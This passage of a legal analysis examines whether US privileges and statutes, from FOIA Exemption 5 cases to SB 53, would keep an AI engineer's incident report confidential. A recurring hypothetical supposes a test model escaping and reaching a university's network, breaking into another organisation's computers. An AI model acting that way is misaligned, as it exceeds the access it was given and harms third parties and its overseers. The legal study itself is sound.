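The evidence for the privilege in *Weber* was mainly an affidavit from the general in charge of Air Force safety investigations. He swore that much of what witnesses told investigators was conjecture and opinion, that they spoke openly because they were promised confidentiality, and that without this promise investigators would often fail to find the exact cause of a crash. The Air Force also credited its safety program, which included the confidential reports as a major part, with a long decline in accidents, from 665 aircraft and 781 lives lost in 1950 to 83 aircraft and 77 lives lost in 1979.

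Those figures are very weak evidence about the effect of confidentiality. Aircraft, training and maintenance also changed over the 29 years, and nobody compared the Air Force with a similar service that did not promise confidentiality.

Weber Aircraft argued that the privilege was unnecessary because the NTSB investigated civilian crashes without it. The government replied that the NTSB can compel witnesses to testify, while military safety investigators have no subpoena power. That is a fair reply for a manufacturer's engineer, who can refuse to talk. But the government conceded in its brief that the Air Force could order its members to testify, and both statements in the case came from members. The argument that witnesses would stay silent without the privilege was therefore strongest for civilians, whose statements the Court did not consider.

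At oral argument the government's lawyer, Samuel Alito, who later became a justice, said that safety investigators had compared the two sets of statements in hundreds of cases, and that the confidential ones often contained valuable information missing from the others. He called the second investigation "a sort of control group". Justice Rehnquist found it odd that people would say more when they had not sworn to tell the whole truth. Chief Justice Burger asked whether the safety board might have asked better questions. Alito thought it unlikely, since both boards consisted of experienced officers.

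Alito gave no figures. The promise offered both secrecy and protection from discipline, so the comparison could not show which of the two made people talk. Witnesses who had already told the safety board about a mistake in a confidential interview may also have felt less need to repeat it in public, so their sworn testimony might have been fuller without that interview.

The Justice Department argued that it did not have to prove a sound empirical basis for the privilege, because the only issue was whether Exemption 5 included it. This was legally correct, but it meant that the Court never tested whether the privilege had such a basis. Some journalists raised that question soon afterwards in the D.C. Circuit's *Badhwar v. United States Department of the Air Force* (1987). They had asked the Army, Navy and Air Force for accident reports, and they compared military with civilian accident data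 to argue that secrecy made flying less safe. The judges declined to weigh the statistics. They said that Exemption 5 applies the rules of discovery as they stand, so anyone who wanted to change those rules should bring a discovery case.

In 1963 the court relied on the Inspector General's word, in 1984 the justices assumed that the privilege was valid, and in 1987 the judges said that a FOIA case was the wrong place to question it. The claim that witnesses need confidentiality to speak freely may still be true. A pilot who might lose his career has an obvious reason to hold back, and the Court's remark that the government would never have got the information without the promise of confidentiality is plausible. But the claim rests on an officer's opinion and common sense, and an agency that wanted to extend the privilege to a new industry should expect a judge to ask for more evidence. The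 2016 requirement to show foreseeable harm makes that more likely, since a general statement that witnesses need confidentiality may not satisfy it.

The Defense Department still uses the privilege, according to The Mobility Forum's *The DoD Safety Privilege*, an article in a military safety magazine.

### The mine collapse

On August 6, 2007, the Crandall Canyon Mine in Utah collapsed and killed six miners. Ten days later, a second collapse killed three rescuers. The Department of Labor set up an independent team to examine how its own mine-safety agency had performed, and the team interviewed 59 witnesses. The mine's owner, UtahAmerican Energy, requested the transcripts under FOIA. The department argued that an "accident investigation privilege" derived from *Machin* covered twelve of them.

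In *UtahAmerican Energy, Inc. v. U.S. Department of Labor* (2010), Judge Richard Leon of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected the argument. He could not find the phrase in any federal case. Every decision in Washington that had applied the privilege concerned an air crash, and he thought courts should read FOIA exemptions narrowly. The department cited two trial court decisions from elsewhere that had gone further. He distinguished one, from Massachusetts, because the military had compiled the information and national security might have been at stake. The other was a 1968 Pennsylvania shipyard case that, as far as he could tell, no court in Washington had cited.

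The department appealed. While the appeal was pending, UtahAmerican's subsidiary reached a plea agreement with the government, and the department gave up its claim that releasing the transcripts would interfere with law enforcement. In *UtahAmerican Energy, Inc. v. Department of Labor* (2012), the D.C. Circuit therefore told the department to produce the transcripts of 47 witnesses, except for any passages that other exemptions covered. For the remaining twelve, the department had also claimed Exemption 7(C), the law-enforcement privacy exemption, and the company had not contested it. The court said it did not need to decide whether Exemption 5 applied, and it sent the case back for Judge Leon to clarify his order.

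The appeals court neither adopted nor rejected his ruling on the privilege, so it remains one trial judge's opinion. The twelve witnesses had a good claim to secrecy in the end, but it came from their privacy and not from having spoken to accident investigators. An AI engineer who spoke to a research office could not count on the same result, because the office's notes would probably not be law-enforcement records.

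### When does an outsider's statement count as internal?

Even if the privilege extends beyond air crashes, FOIA's Exemption 5 protects only internal government documents, and an AI company's employee is not part of the government. The *Machin* court did not face this issue because the case predated FOIA and concerned a subpoena.

In *Badhwar*, the D.C. Circuit set aside a trial judge's order to release the factual parts of reports that manufacturers' representatives had written for military accident boards. The judges reasoned that when Boeing engineers speak frankly about defects in a crashed Boeing plane, releasing even the facts they volunteered would undermine the promise of confidentiality that got them to talk. They considered an outside expert "without an ax to grind" different because he has nothing to hide. By this test, an AI developer's own engineers would have a better claim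 to confidentiality than an independent evaluator whom an agency hired to examine the same model.

But the judges in *Badhwar* did not discuss whether the contractors' reports met the requirement that documents be internal. The Supreme Court applied that requirement much more strictly in *Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association* (2001). The Interior Department had exchanged papers with Indian tribes about how to divide scarce water in the Klamath River Basin, and other water users requested them. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Rules in Exemption 5 Case* (2001), the justices unanimously ordered the department to release the papers. They recognised that appeals courts had treated some consultants' reports as internal, because a consultant usually advises the agency without representing an interest of its own. The tribes, however,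 were asking the agency to support their claim to water at the expense of competitors.

*Klamath* can be read as excluding anyone with a stake in the matter, or only people who want a government benefit that others are competing for. The choice between these readings was crucial in *Jobe v. National Transportation Safety Board* (2021), decided by the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. A sightseeing helicopter had crashed in Hawaii in 2011, killing the pilot and all four passengers. The NTSB investigated with help from the operator and from the French companies that had made the helicopter and its engine. Tony Jobe, a lawyer for the victims' families, asked for the messages between the NTSB and these companies.

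The trial judge ruled that these companies were too self-interested to count as consultants, since they were also preparing for the lawsuits that were bound to follow. The Fifth Circuit called it a close question but reversed. It adopted the narrower reading of *Klamath* and noted that the NTSB supervises the companies, does not assign liability, and needs technical advice from the people who know the aircraft best. But the ruling established only that the messages were internal documents. The NTSB still had to show that a recognised privilege covered them, so the court sent the case back to decide that question.

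The Cato Institute's *Jobe v. NTSB* argues that a private party with an obvious conflict of interest cannot be "intra-agency". Cato is a libertarian think tank that opposed the agency's position, but the wording of the statute supports its argument. Several Ninth Circuit judges have also written that the exemption leaves no room for outside consultants, though a majority of that court disagreed. Another objection is that it is unfair for companies to see the investigation from the inside when victims' families do not. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, accident victims' lawyers complain that this gives manufacturers an advantage in court.

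### Facts and judgement in civil accident inquiries

Civil investigators rely more on another privilege within Exemption 5, which protects an agency's deliberations before it makes a decision. It covers drafts, advice and recommendations, but usually not purely factual material. *Wolk Law Firm v. USA Natl. Transp. Safety Bd* (2019), decided by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, shows how broadly the privilege can apply. A law firm for air-crash victims and the parents of a man who had died wanted the NTSB's papers on seven accidents.

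The judge read the disputed documents in private and upheld the agency's use of the exemption, even though the NTSB was trying to explain accidents, not set policy. He held that the facts in some of the papers were protected too, because investigators had used their judgement in selecting and interpreting them. The same firm lost another case, over twelve more investigations, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's summary of *Wolk Law Firm v. NTSB* (2021).

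This privilege would help an agency keep its own analysis of AI incidents private. If an official read ten engineers' reports, picked out the details that seemed important and recommended a warning to developers, the official's memo would probably be protected. The ten reports would not gain the same protection just because the official had read them. An engineer's account of which network the model reached is factual, and she wrote it before any official had exercised judgement about it.

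### An AI engineer and a civilian agency

No reported decision addresses whether Exemption 5 covers a private AI employee's statement to a civilian agency. To withhold the statement under that exemption, the agency would have to show both that it counts as an internal document and that the *Machin* privilege or another privilege applies to it.

An agency's best case for confidentiality would start from an investigation it had opened itself. Suppose officials ask the engineer to explain how the model escaped, promise in writing to use her answers only for safety, and have no power to make her answer. Her position would resemble that of the Boeing engineer in *Badhwar* and the helicopter companies in *Jobe*. She wants no benefit at a competitor's expense, so the narrower reading of *Klamath* does not exclude her. In *Machin*, the court referred to an "important Government program" and said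 that disclosure might "perhaps even" harm national security, which suggests that a program need not be military. Congress has also left the courts free to develop privileges case by case, as the Supreme Court noted in *Weber*. The agency could add that an AI model breaking into other organisations' computers is a national security matter in any case.

The argument for disclosure is that protecting these reports would require a court to extend the privilege in several ways at once. The Supreme Court has never decided that the privilege is valid, and *Weber* applied it only to Air Force personnel. The only time an agency asked a judge in Washington to extend it to another kind of accident, the judge refused. The Air Force could also point to a public investigation of the same crash, with sworn testimony from the same witnesses. If a civilian office ran a single confidential inquiry, withholding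 the statements might leave the public with no account at all. If the office could compel answers or passed the reports to enforcement officials, its argument that people would talk only if promised confidentiality would be much weaker.

The engineer's position is worse if she writes to the agency without being asked, because it is then hard to call her a consultant. If she also wants a whistleblower award or is in a dispute with her employer, a court might see her as an advocate for herself, though *Klamath* does not quite fit because it concerned people competing for a limited benefit.

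Under present law, the case for disclosing the substance of what she says seems stronger than the case for withholding it, though the privacy exemptions would probably protect her name. The Fifth Circuit's ruling would help an agency less than it appears to, since a requester can choose to sue in Washington. Courts there also accept consultants' reports as internal documents, but the agency would have to overcome Judge Leon's reasoning on the privilege.

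Even if the agency won completely, the engineer would not control whether her statement was released. According to Wilson Elser's *Westlaw Today Publishes Tobin and Braude Article on Recent 5th Circuit Ruling*, two lawyers who represent parties to crash investigations said of *Jobe* that the NTSB, not the company that sent the communications, decides which ones to release. An engineer relying on Exemption 5 would likewise depend on the agency to invoke it.

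## Which statutes make confidentiality hold, and against whom?

Several American statutes keep safety reports confidential, but most do so only against some of the people who might request them. The broadest is the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005, which protects a hospital's safety analysis from journalists, litigants and licensing boards, and from prosecutors in all but a few cases. Other laws exempt a report from public-records requests but not from discovery in a lawsuit. Congress wrote none of these laws for AI companies, but people who design reporting schemes for AI borrow from them.

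In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim look at nine industries with their own reporting systems and observe that these systems rarely aim both to help an industry learn from its mistakes and to hold people responsible for them. Someone who expects a fine is unlikely to report to the body that imposes it. Each law therefore has to settle both whether outsiders may read a report and whether the authorities may use it against whoever sent it.

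### NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System

In 1975 the FAA began inviting pilots and air traffic controllers to report hazards in exchange for some protection from punishment. Many did not trust an agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over receiving the reports in 1976 and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf ever since. Anyone in aviation can use it, including cabin crew and mechanics.

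The reporter's name and contact details go on a strip at the top of the form. NASA's analysts read the report, decide whether the hazard needs an immediate alert, and may phone the reporter with questions. They then date-stamp the strip and return it, and NASA keeps no copy. They remove the names of people and companies, and blur or delete dates and other identifying details, before adding the report to a public, searchable database.

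The promise of confidentiality is unusually easy to keep once the analysts return the strip bearing the reporter's name, because a subpoena cannot produce a name that NASA no longer has. Before then, the system has no secrecy statute of its own to protect the name. If a records request arrived, NASA would have to rely on the ordinary privacy exemptions, which would not stop a court order.

An FAA regulation, 14 CFR 91.25, prevents the agency from using these reports "in any enforcement action". The FAA may still learn of the same mistake from radar or another pilot and record a violation. But it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if the mistake was inadvertent, did not show a lack of competence, and came after five years without another violation, and if the pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within ten days. The stamped strip that NASA returns is the proof. These protections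 bind only the FAA, so the pilot's employer and a passenger's lawyer are free to ask about the same flight.

NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System does not cover accidents or criminal offences. NASA sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the NTSB and the FAA, with the reporters' names still attached. The system therefore suits near misses and small violations.

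That boundary would be harder to draw for AI. Intentionally breaking into another organisation's computers is a federal crime, but it is unclear how the law applies when an AI agent does it during a company's test. The engineer whose model reached the university's network could not be sure whether she was reporting a near miss or evidence of an offence. An AI version of NASA's system would need a written rule for telling the two apart before it accepted any reports. Otherwise, its most useful reporters would risk having their names sent to prosecutors.

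### Programmes that the FAA chooses to protect

The FAA also wanted data from the airlines' Flight Operational Quality Assurance programmes, in which airlines record routine flights and look for signs of trouble. The airlines would not let officials take the data off their premises for further study because they feared that FOIA would then make it public (FAA, 2022).

In 1996 Congress enacted 49 U.S.C. § 40123, *Protection of voluntarily submitted information*, which bars the FAA from disclosing "voluntarily-provided safety or security related information" if its Administrator makes certain findings. The FAA's regulations, in 14 CFR Part 193, divide these findings into five. The agency must find that people provide the information voluntarily, that it concerns safety or security, that disclosure would discourage people from providing more of the same kind, that the information helps the FAA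 do its safety and security work, and that withholding it is consistent with that work.

The FAA then issues an order that designates the information as protected. Anyone, including an individual, can propose a programme, and the order can cover a single participant or a whole class. Once the order exists, the FAA does not release the information in response to a FOIA request. Under the 1958 statute in *Robertson*, officials decided case by case, but under Part 193 the FAA uses its judgement mainly when it decides whether to issue the order. Section 40123 does not protect a mechanic who writes to the agency outside a designated programme, even if the official who answers the letter promises confidentiality.

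The order is weaker against other kinds of demand. If someone subpoenas the information, the FAA asks the submitter whether to release it, and if either the FAA or the submitter objects, the FAA waits for a court order. Part 193 does not limit the FAA's own use of the information for enforcement, so each programme needs a separate policy on that. The FAA may disclose protected information to carry out a criminal investigation or correct a continuing danger, and may share it with other agencies that promise in writing to protect it. The order covers only information that arrives through the programme, so it does not protect the same facts if the FAA gets them from another source.

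In 2024 Congress amended section 40123 to cite FOIA's Exemption 3, which removes any doubt about whether the section qualifies, and to cover third parties that receive information from the FAA. Congress also gave the FAA 180 days to review Part 193 and make sure that it protected a list of named programmes, including one through which airline employees report safety problems. The review had to include section 44735, a 2012 law that protects several of these programmes from FOIA without requiring the FAA to make findings.

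In August 2025 the FAA proposed to extend the protection to a newer body, the U.S. Aviation Safety Team, and to its Aerospace National Safety Issue Registry. Airlines, manufacturers, unions and others use the registry to report hazards that may affect a whole segment of the industry. *Notice of Proposed Order Designating U.S. Aviation Safety Team (USAST)* (2025) would protect what they submit, including the submitter's details, until the team validates an issue and approves making it public. The protection would have no end date.

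This registry is close to what an AI industry exchange might look like. Other developers could easily face the same hazard as the engineer's misconfigured software mirror, and they would want to know about it before the public did. But the proposal shows how little evidence the FAA needs for its findings. The agency supports its finding that disclosure would discourage reporting by asserting that participants would be reluctant to share sensitive information that might become public, and it offers no data on how often that has happened. NATA (2025), an aviation trade association, made the same argument in supporting the order. No final version appears to have been published.

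The proposed protection does not apply to reports that involve possible crimes, falsification, substance abuse, or reckless or intentional misconduct. It also excludes reports that "generally demonstrate a lack of care, judgment, or responsibility". Many near misses involve somebody's lack of care, and a report about the colleague who loosened the network rule could easily fall under that phrase.

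### Information volunteered to accident investigators

Congress gave the NTSB a similar power in the same year. The Senate committee that considered the bill said one purpose was to exempt voluntarily supplied aviation data from FOIA. The provision, 49 U.S.C. 1114(b)(3), forbids the NTSB, and any agency that gets information from it, to disclose "voluntarily provided safety-related information" if the NTSB finds that disclosure would inhibit people from providing that type of information.

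The information must also be unrelated to the NTSB's authority to investigate accidents and incidents, which removes most of the protection's value for a witness. A mechanic who volunteers what he saw before a crash cannot benefit, though an airline that gives the agency years of data on runway near misses can. ARSA, which represents aircraft repair stations, objected in response to a rule the NTSB proposed in 2014. Commenters had asked for stronger protection of voluntary submissions, and the NTSB had answered that it was "uncertain that it could withhold" them from a FOIA requester without a statutory exemption.

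An AI law that copied section 1114(b)(3) would protect a developer's general safety data, but not an engineer's account of a model's escape if the agency was investigating that escape. Section 1114(b)(3) also does not bar discovery of the information or its use as evidence. 49 U.S.C. 1154 keeps the NTSB's own accident reports out of lawsuits for damages, but it does not cover the information people gave the agency.

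### Congress and the state courts

To keep a report out of a lawsuit, Congress has to set rules for courts, including the state courts where many injury claims begin. The Supreme Court upheld such a rule in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). Ignacio Guillen's wife died in a July 1996 collision at an intersection that Pierce County, Washington, had already applied for federal money to make safer. Guillen asked for records of earlier crashes there, sued the county, and sought information through discovery.

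The county relied on 23 U.S.C. 409, a federal statute covering data that authorities compile or collect to identify dangerous roads under the federal highway programme. Such data "shall not be subject to discovery or admitted into evidence" in federal or state court in a damages claim over an accident at a place the data covers. Washington's highest court held that Congress had exceeded its powers by enacting the statute.

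The justices unanimously rejected that view. Justice Thomas wrote that Congress could reasonably believe that states would collect crash data more diligently if plaintiffs could not use it against them, and that better data would make the roads safer. Congress's power over interstate commerce supported the rule, which bound state judges.

But the Court also read the statute narrowly, as it does with any privilege, because privileges get in the way of finding the truth. The statute protected crash reports held by the county office that had collected them for its funding application, but not the sheriff's originals, because the sheriff had gathered them for ordinary policing. This reading left plaintiffs no worse off than if the highway programme had never existed.

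Congress could therefore keep an AI safety report out of a California court. Under the same narrow reading, though, the protection would probably cover only what somebody wrote or gathered for the reporting programme, so the evaluation logs that the engineer's company keeps anyway would remain open to discovery.

### The patient safety act

The 2005 act applies the same power to medicine and protects reports from almost every kind of demand. It created patient safety organisations, outside bodies that collect and analyse reports from hospitals and clinics. The federal health department lists those that qualify. The act calls the protected material "patient safety work product". This includes reports and analyses that a healthcare provider assembles for one of these organisations and sends to it, the organisation's own analysis, and anything that reveals the deliberations of the provider's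 reporting system.

Under the U.S. Code, this material "shall be confidential and shall not be disclosed". A separate subsection makes it privileged, regardless of any other federal, state or local law. The privilege blocks subpoenas, discovery, FOIA and state public-records requests, and use as evidence in civil, criminal or administrative proceedings. It also applies in disciplinary cases against the provider. A judge in a criminal case can order disclosure only after reading the material in private and finding that it contains evidence of a crime, matters to the case, and is not reasonably available elsewhere.

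A document generally stays protected after a permitted disclosure. If a hospital shares one with a research contractor in this way, for example, the contractor's copy remains privileged and the hospital keeps its own protection. This matters for AI because a single near miss may interest the developer, a cloud provider and several outside testers.

The act also protects the person who reports. A provider may not dismiss an employee, refuse a promotion or take similar action because the employee reported in good faith, either directly to the patient safety organisation or to the provider for onward reporting. The employee can sue for reinstatement and back pay, and a state hospital cannot claim the privilege unless the state has agreed to face such lawsuits. The act also sets a civil penalty of up to $10,000 for each knowing or reckless disclosure of identifiable material, defined to include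 anything that would reveal who made the report. FOIA's privacy exemptions let an agency withhold a reporter's name but set no such penalty for revealing it.

The act's limits resemble those in *Guillen*. It does not protect medical records, billing information or other original records, and a hospital cannot protect a separate document by sending a copy to a patient safety organisation. Disputes tend to arise over paperwork that serves two purposes. In 2017, Florida's highest court ruled that the act does not protect records that state law also requires a hospital to keep.

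An AI developer cannot claim the federal privilege in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act because it is not a licensed healthcare provider. A nurse who reports a dangerous recommendation by a hospital's diagnostic software can claim the privilege if the hospital takes part in the act's reporting system. An employee of the software's developer who reported the same fault would have no federal privilege.

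### Offshore drilling and the statistics law

SafeOCS, the offshore oil industry's near-miss reporting system, took its first reports in 2015. Workers and operators can send reports to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics rather than to the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, which regulates offshore drilling. The statistics bureau is in a different department and has no power over oil companies.

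The Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act, which Congress passed in 2002 and renewed in 2018, protects information that an agency collects under a pledge of confidentiality and only for statistics. Agency staff must use the information "exclusively for statistical purposes" and may not disclose it in identifiable form for any other use without the consent of the person or company that supplied it. Those other uses include regulation, law enforcement and court proceedings, and the act expressly lists disclosure under FOIA among them. An official who knowingly breaks the rule commits a felony and faces up to five years in prison.

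The statistics act is the nearest American law comes to giving an agency's promise legal force. The D.C. Circuit held in *Ackerly* that a pledge cannot override FOIA by itself, but under the act a pledge is one of the conditions that trigger a statutory ban on disclosure. The act also leaves the agency able to do little with a particular report except count it and study it alongside others. For example, the agency can publish a trend in failing valves but cannot send an inspector to a rig because of a report.

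A statistical office could collect reports of AI near misses on the same terms. This would be harder for the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which would have to keep the reports entirely separate from its work with developers. The act also governs only what the agency does with the information it holds, so an oil company's own investigation file is still subject to the usual disclosure demands.

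### The names of people who report drug reactions

A Food and Drug Administration (FDA) rule protects less of the report but binds more people. Doctors, patients and others can voluntarily report suspected drug reactions or medical device failures to the agency or a manufacturer. Under 21 CFR 20.63(f), neither the FDA nor a manufacturer that holds the report may disclose the name of the reporter or patient, or anything else that would identify them, "in response to a request, demand, or order".

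This rule is unusual because it is a regulation, which an agency can issue without a new act of Congress if its existing powers are broad enough, and because it covers the private company's copy, which FOIA exemptions never do. It also overrides any state law that would permit or require disclosure, so a plaintiff in state court normally cannot use discovery to get a reporting doctor's name from a drug company. One exception allows a court to order disclosure in a malpractice case between the reporter and the patient.

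The rest of the report has no special protection, and the rule does not cover people whom federal law requires to report. It also does not stop the FDA from acting on what it learns. An engineer who mainly wants her name kept confidential might still prefer this model to several of the others, provided that the technical details do not identify her.

### The two cyber laws

AI incidents often look like security incidents, so AI policy has drawn most directly on the laws on sharing cyber information. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015) allows private parties to share "cyber threat indicators" (roughly, technical information that describes a threat or a security vulnerability) and "defensive measures" with the government and with each other.

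The U.S. Code requires the government to withhold cyber threat information shared under the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act from the public "without discretion", under Exemption 3 and under state and local disclosure laws. Agencies may use the information only for listed purposes. No federal, state or local government may use it to regulate a private party's lawful activities, including through enforcement, although it can inform new cybersecurity rules. Prosecutors may use it for certain crimes, including computer fraud. The act also bars lawsuits over the sharing itself, but unlike the patient safety act, its provisions on shared information do not include a general ban on discovery and use in evidence. A company that shares an indicator can therefore still be sued over the breach it describes, and the other side can ask for the underlying files.

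Only part of the engineer's report would qualify. The flaw in the software mirror is a security vulnerability, so a description of it could be an indicator. Her complaint that managers were rushing the tests is not an indicator, and a company sharing the report is supposed to remove personal details unrelated to the threat.

The act has also lapsed twice since its original expiry date of September 30, 2025, first during that autumn's government shutdown and again early in 2026, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). A law passed on February 3 renewed it retroactively, according to Wiley Connect's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). The current extension ends on December 11, 2026. The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the act to 2035, but the Senate had not begun floor debate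 on its own version by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). As the December deadline approached, the two chambers had not agreed on overall spending levels for the government, whose current funding runs out the same day, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’*.

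Under the act's expiry clause, information shared while the act was in force stays protected. Anyone who shares information during a lapse depends on Congress again making the renewal retroactive. The uncertainty already affects AI. Industry groups told Congress that a lapse would endanger Gold Eagle, a Treasury clearinghouse that brings companies and agencies together to find and fix software vulnerabilities with the help of AI.

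California legislators have used CISA 2015 as a model. The March 2025 version of the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 979* (2025) cited the act and called for a state "playbook" for sharing information about AI security threats. It made the shared information confidential and barred its disclosure, with an exception for approved state staff and contractors, but did not expressly mention discovery or evidence.

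The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours. These reports, and voluntary ones to the same agency, are exempt from FOIA and state public-records laws. No court or regulator may receive a report in evidence or allow discovery of it. The same ban covers drafts and other records created "for the sole purpose" of preparing or submitting the report.

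Those words would not protect the engineer's two pages from discovery, even if the company copied whole paragraphs into its official filing, because she wrote them the morning after the test to warn her colleagues. The duty would probably not fall on her employer anyway, since it applies to the organisation that experiences the incident, which here would be the university.

CIRCIA also restricts enforcement, but it protects companies that report on time much better than those that wait for a subpoena. A government may not regulate a company using information it obtained solely through the company's report, unless it has expressly allowed such reports to meet its own reporting requirements. If a company fails to report and the agency has to subpoena it, the agency may pass the answers to the Attorney General or a regulator for prosecution or enforcement.

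Nobody has to report under CIRCIA yet. The agency missed its September 2026 target for publishing the final rule and sent the rule to the White House for review on October 1, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer* (2026). The agency estimated that the proposed rule would cover about 316,000 organisations. The final rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026).

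### What the strongest laws share

The laws that protect reports best take the decision to release them away from the official who holds them. Most FOIA exemptions are optional, so a new administration or press officials worried about publicity can choose to publish a record that an exemption covers. The Patient Safety Act forbids disclosure outright, and CISA 2015 expressly removes discretion. CIRCIA only makes reports "exempt" from FOIA, but it also limits the government to a closed list of uses, which does not include publishing a company's report to satisfy a journalist.

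The patient safety act and CIRCIA protect reports from discovery and use as evidence, as well as from public-records requests. The statistics law gives the agency's copy much the same protection by forbidding any use in court proceedings. CISA 2015 protects reports from FOIA requests as firmly as any of these laws, but it doesn't bar their use in court, so an AI bill that copied it word for word would leave the engineer's employer with little protection in a lawsuit.

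The table shows what each law blocks. In every case the underlying facts remain open to proof by other means.

| Law or programme | Public-records requests | Discovery | Use as evidence | Use in enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System | Name only, because NASA returns it | Name only, at NASA | No | Yes, against the FAA, except for accidents and crimes |
| FAA-designated information (49 U.S.C. 40123, Part 193) | Yes, once the FAA issues an order | No, a court can order release | No | No, unless a separate policy does |
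| Voluntary submissions to the NTSB (49 U.S.C. 1114(b)(3)) | Yes, if unrelated to an accident investigation | No | No | No |
| Patient safety act of 2005 | Yes | Yes, with a narrow criminal exception | Yes, with the same exception | Largely, including professional discipline |
| SafeOCS, under the statistics law | Yes, in identifiable form | Yes, for the agency's copy | Yes, for the agency's copy | Yes |
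| FDA voluntary reports (21 CFR 20.63(f)) | Names only | Names only, except in some malpractice cases | Names only, with the same exception | No |
| CISA 2015 (expires December 11, 2026, unless renewed) | Yes | No | No | Mostly, but not for listed crimes |
| CIRCIA (reporting duty not yet in force) | Yes | Yes, for the report and records made solely for it | Yes, for the same records | Mostly, but not for answers to a subpoena |

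## What do American AI laws protect?

California and New York exempt AI safety filings from disclosure in their frontier AI laws, but each exemption applies only to requests under that state's own public-records law. California's exemption also covers reports from some AI employees, while New York's has no category for employees. Congress has not passed an equivalent, and the bills before it differ widely in how strongly they would protect reports from public disclosure.

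### The records that California exempts

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, exempts three kinds of record from the state's Public Records Act: reports of critical safety incidents submitted to the Office of Emergency Services, reports of developers' assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their own models, and reports that covered employees make under the law's whistleblower chapter. The exemption is in section 22757.13(f) of the Business and Professions Code. Since January 2026, the law has applied to "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Those with over $500 million in annual revenue are "large" frontier developers and have extra duties.

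Unlike the patient safety act, SB 53 does not forbid agencies from releasing these records. It requires the Office of Emergency Services to let only staff with a specific need to know see reports about internal use, but it sets no such limit for reports from employees.

California's constitution requires legislators to justify any new limit on access to public records. For this limit, they said the records may contain information that could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. They did not mention protecting people who report or encouraging others to do so. That omission could matter in a close case, such as when a judge must decide whether to protect a kind of report the law doesn't list. The constitution also requires courts to read limits on access narrowly, and the legislators' stated reason doesn't support protecting people simply because they reported.

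### Reports at the edge of the exemption

A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The engineer who runs overnight evaluations is probably covered. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research organisation LawAI, concludes that most employees whose work relates to AI safety are likely to be covered, but that a court may have to decide. According to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version exempted any "employee report", and legislators later added the word "covered".

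For her report to be exempt, she must not only hold a qualifying job but also make the report under the whistleblower chapter, which requires reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model that listed some files on a university's network and then stopped would be hard to describe as posing such a danger.

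The other is that the company has violated SB 53, which gives her a better argument. A large developer must comply with the safety framework it publishes. If the company promised in its framework to keep test models off the internet, and her colleague's change to the network rule broke that promise, she could reasonably report a violation. If the framework did not cover the point, her two pages might fall outside the exemption even though she is a covered employee.

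If a technician in the company's payroll department found the same logs and wrote to the Attorney General, his letter would not be a covered employee's report, because he is not responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. California's general whistleblower law would still protect him from retaliation if he had reasonable cause to believe that the letter revealed a violation of law. To keep the letter from a journalist, the Attorney General would rely on the older exemption for complaints to that office, which does not depend on the writer's job. For most letters to the Attorney General, the result would therefore be the same with or without SB 53.

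The gap is wider for authorities that the whistleblower chapter does not list. The chapter protects disclosures to the Attorney General, a federal authority and certain people inside the company. If the university in the example is public and the engineer warns its security office, the university holds a public record that section 22757.13(f) does not cover. The university could probably withhold the network details under an exemption for weaknesses in public agencies' own computer systems, but it would find it harder to withhold her opinion that managers were rushing the tests.

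A developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious injury must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. But the exemption for incident reports covers those "submitted to the Office of Emergency Services", so the police would need a different exemption to withhold their copy.

Cal OES's web page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* invites developers and members of the public to "confidentially submit" incident reports and risk summaries, but SB 53 uses the word "confidentially" only for the risk summaries. The payroll technician can use the page as a member of the public, and the exemption covers his report if the event was a critical safety incident. If it was a lesser near miss, a requester could argue that he had not submitted "a report of a critical safety incident." Under *San Gabriel Tribune*, the web page's promise of confidentiality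 could not settle that argument, and Cal OES would have to rely on its general exemption for complaints.

### The reporter's name

Covered employees may also call the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. Under the rule reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, the Attorney General or another agency that reviews the call must keep the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential "during the initial review". The rule does not require confidentiality afterwards, when an investigator may want to question the company.

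Critics have called the lack of confidentiality a serious fault in SB 53. Sophie Luskin, a researcher at Princeton, points out that it requires anonymity in companies' internal channels but mentions a covered employee's confidentiality only in connection with the Attorney General's annual report (Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*). LawAI likewise finds that the law does not require anonymity or confidentiality when employees report to state offices. The hotline rule and the public-records exemption give employees somewhat more protection than these criticisms suggest. Still, nothing in SB 53 forbids an official to tell the employer who complained. Officials also cannot guarantee secrecy, because a court could order informants' names disclosed, as a California state commission warned on its page *Who is a “Whistleblower”?*.

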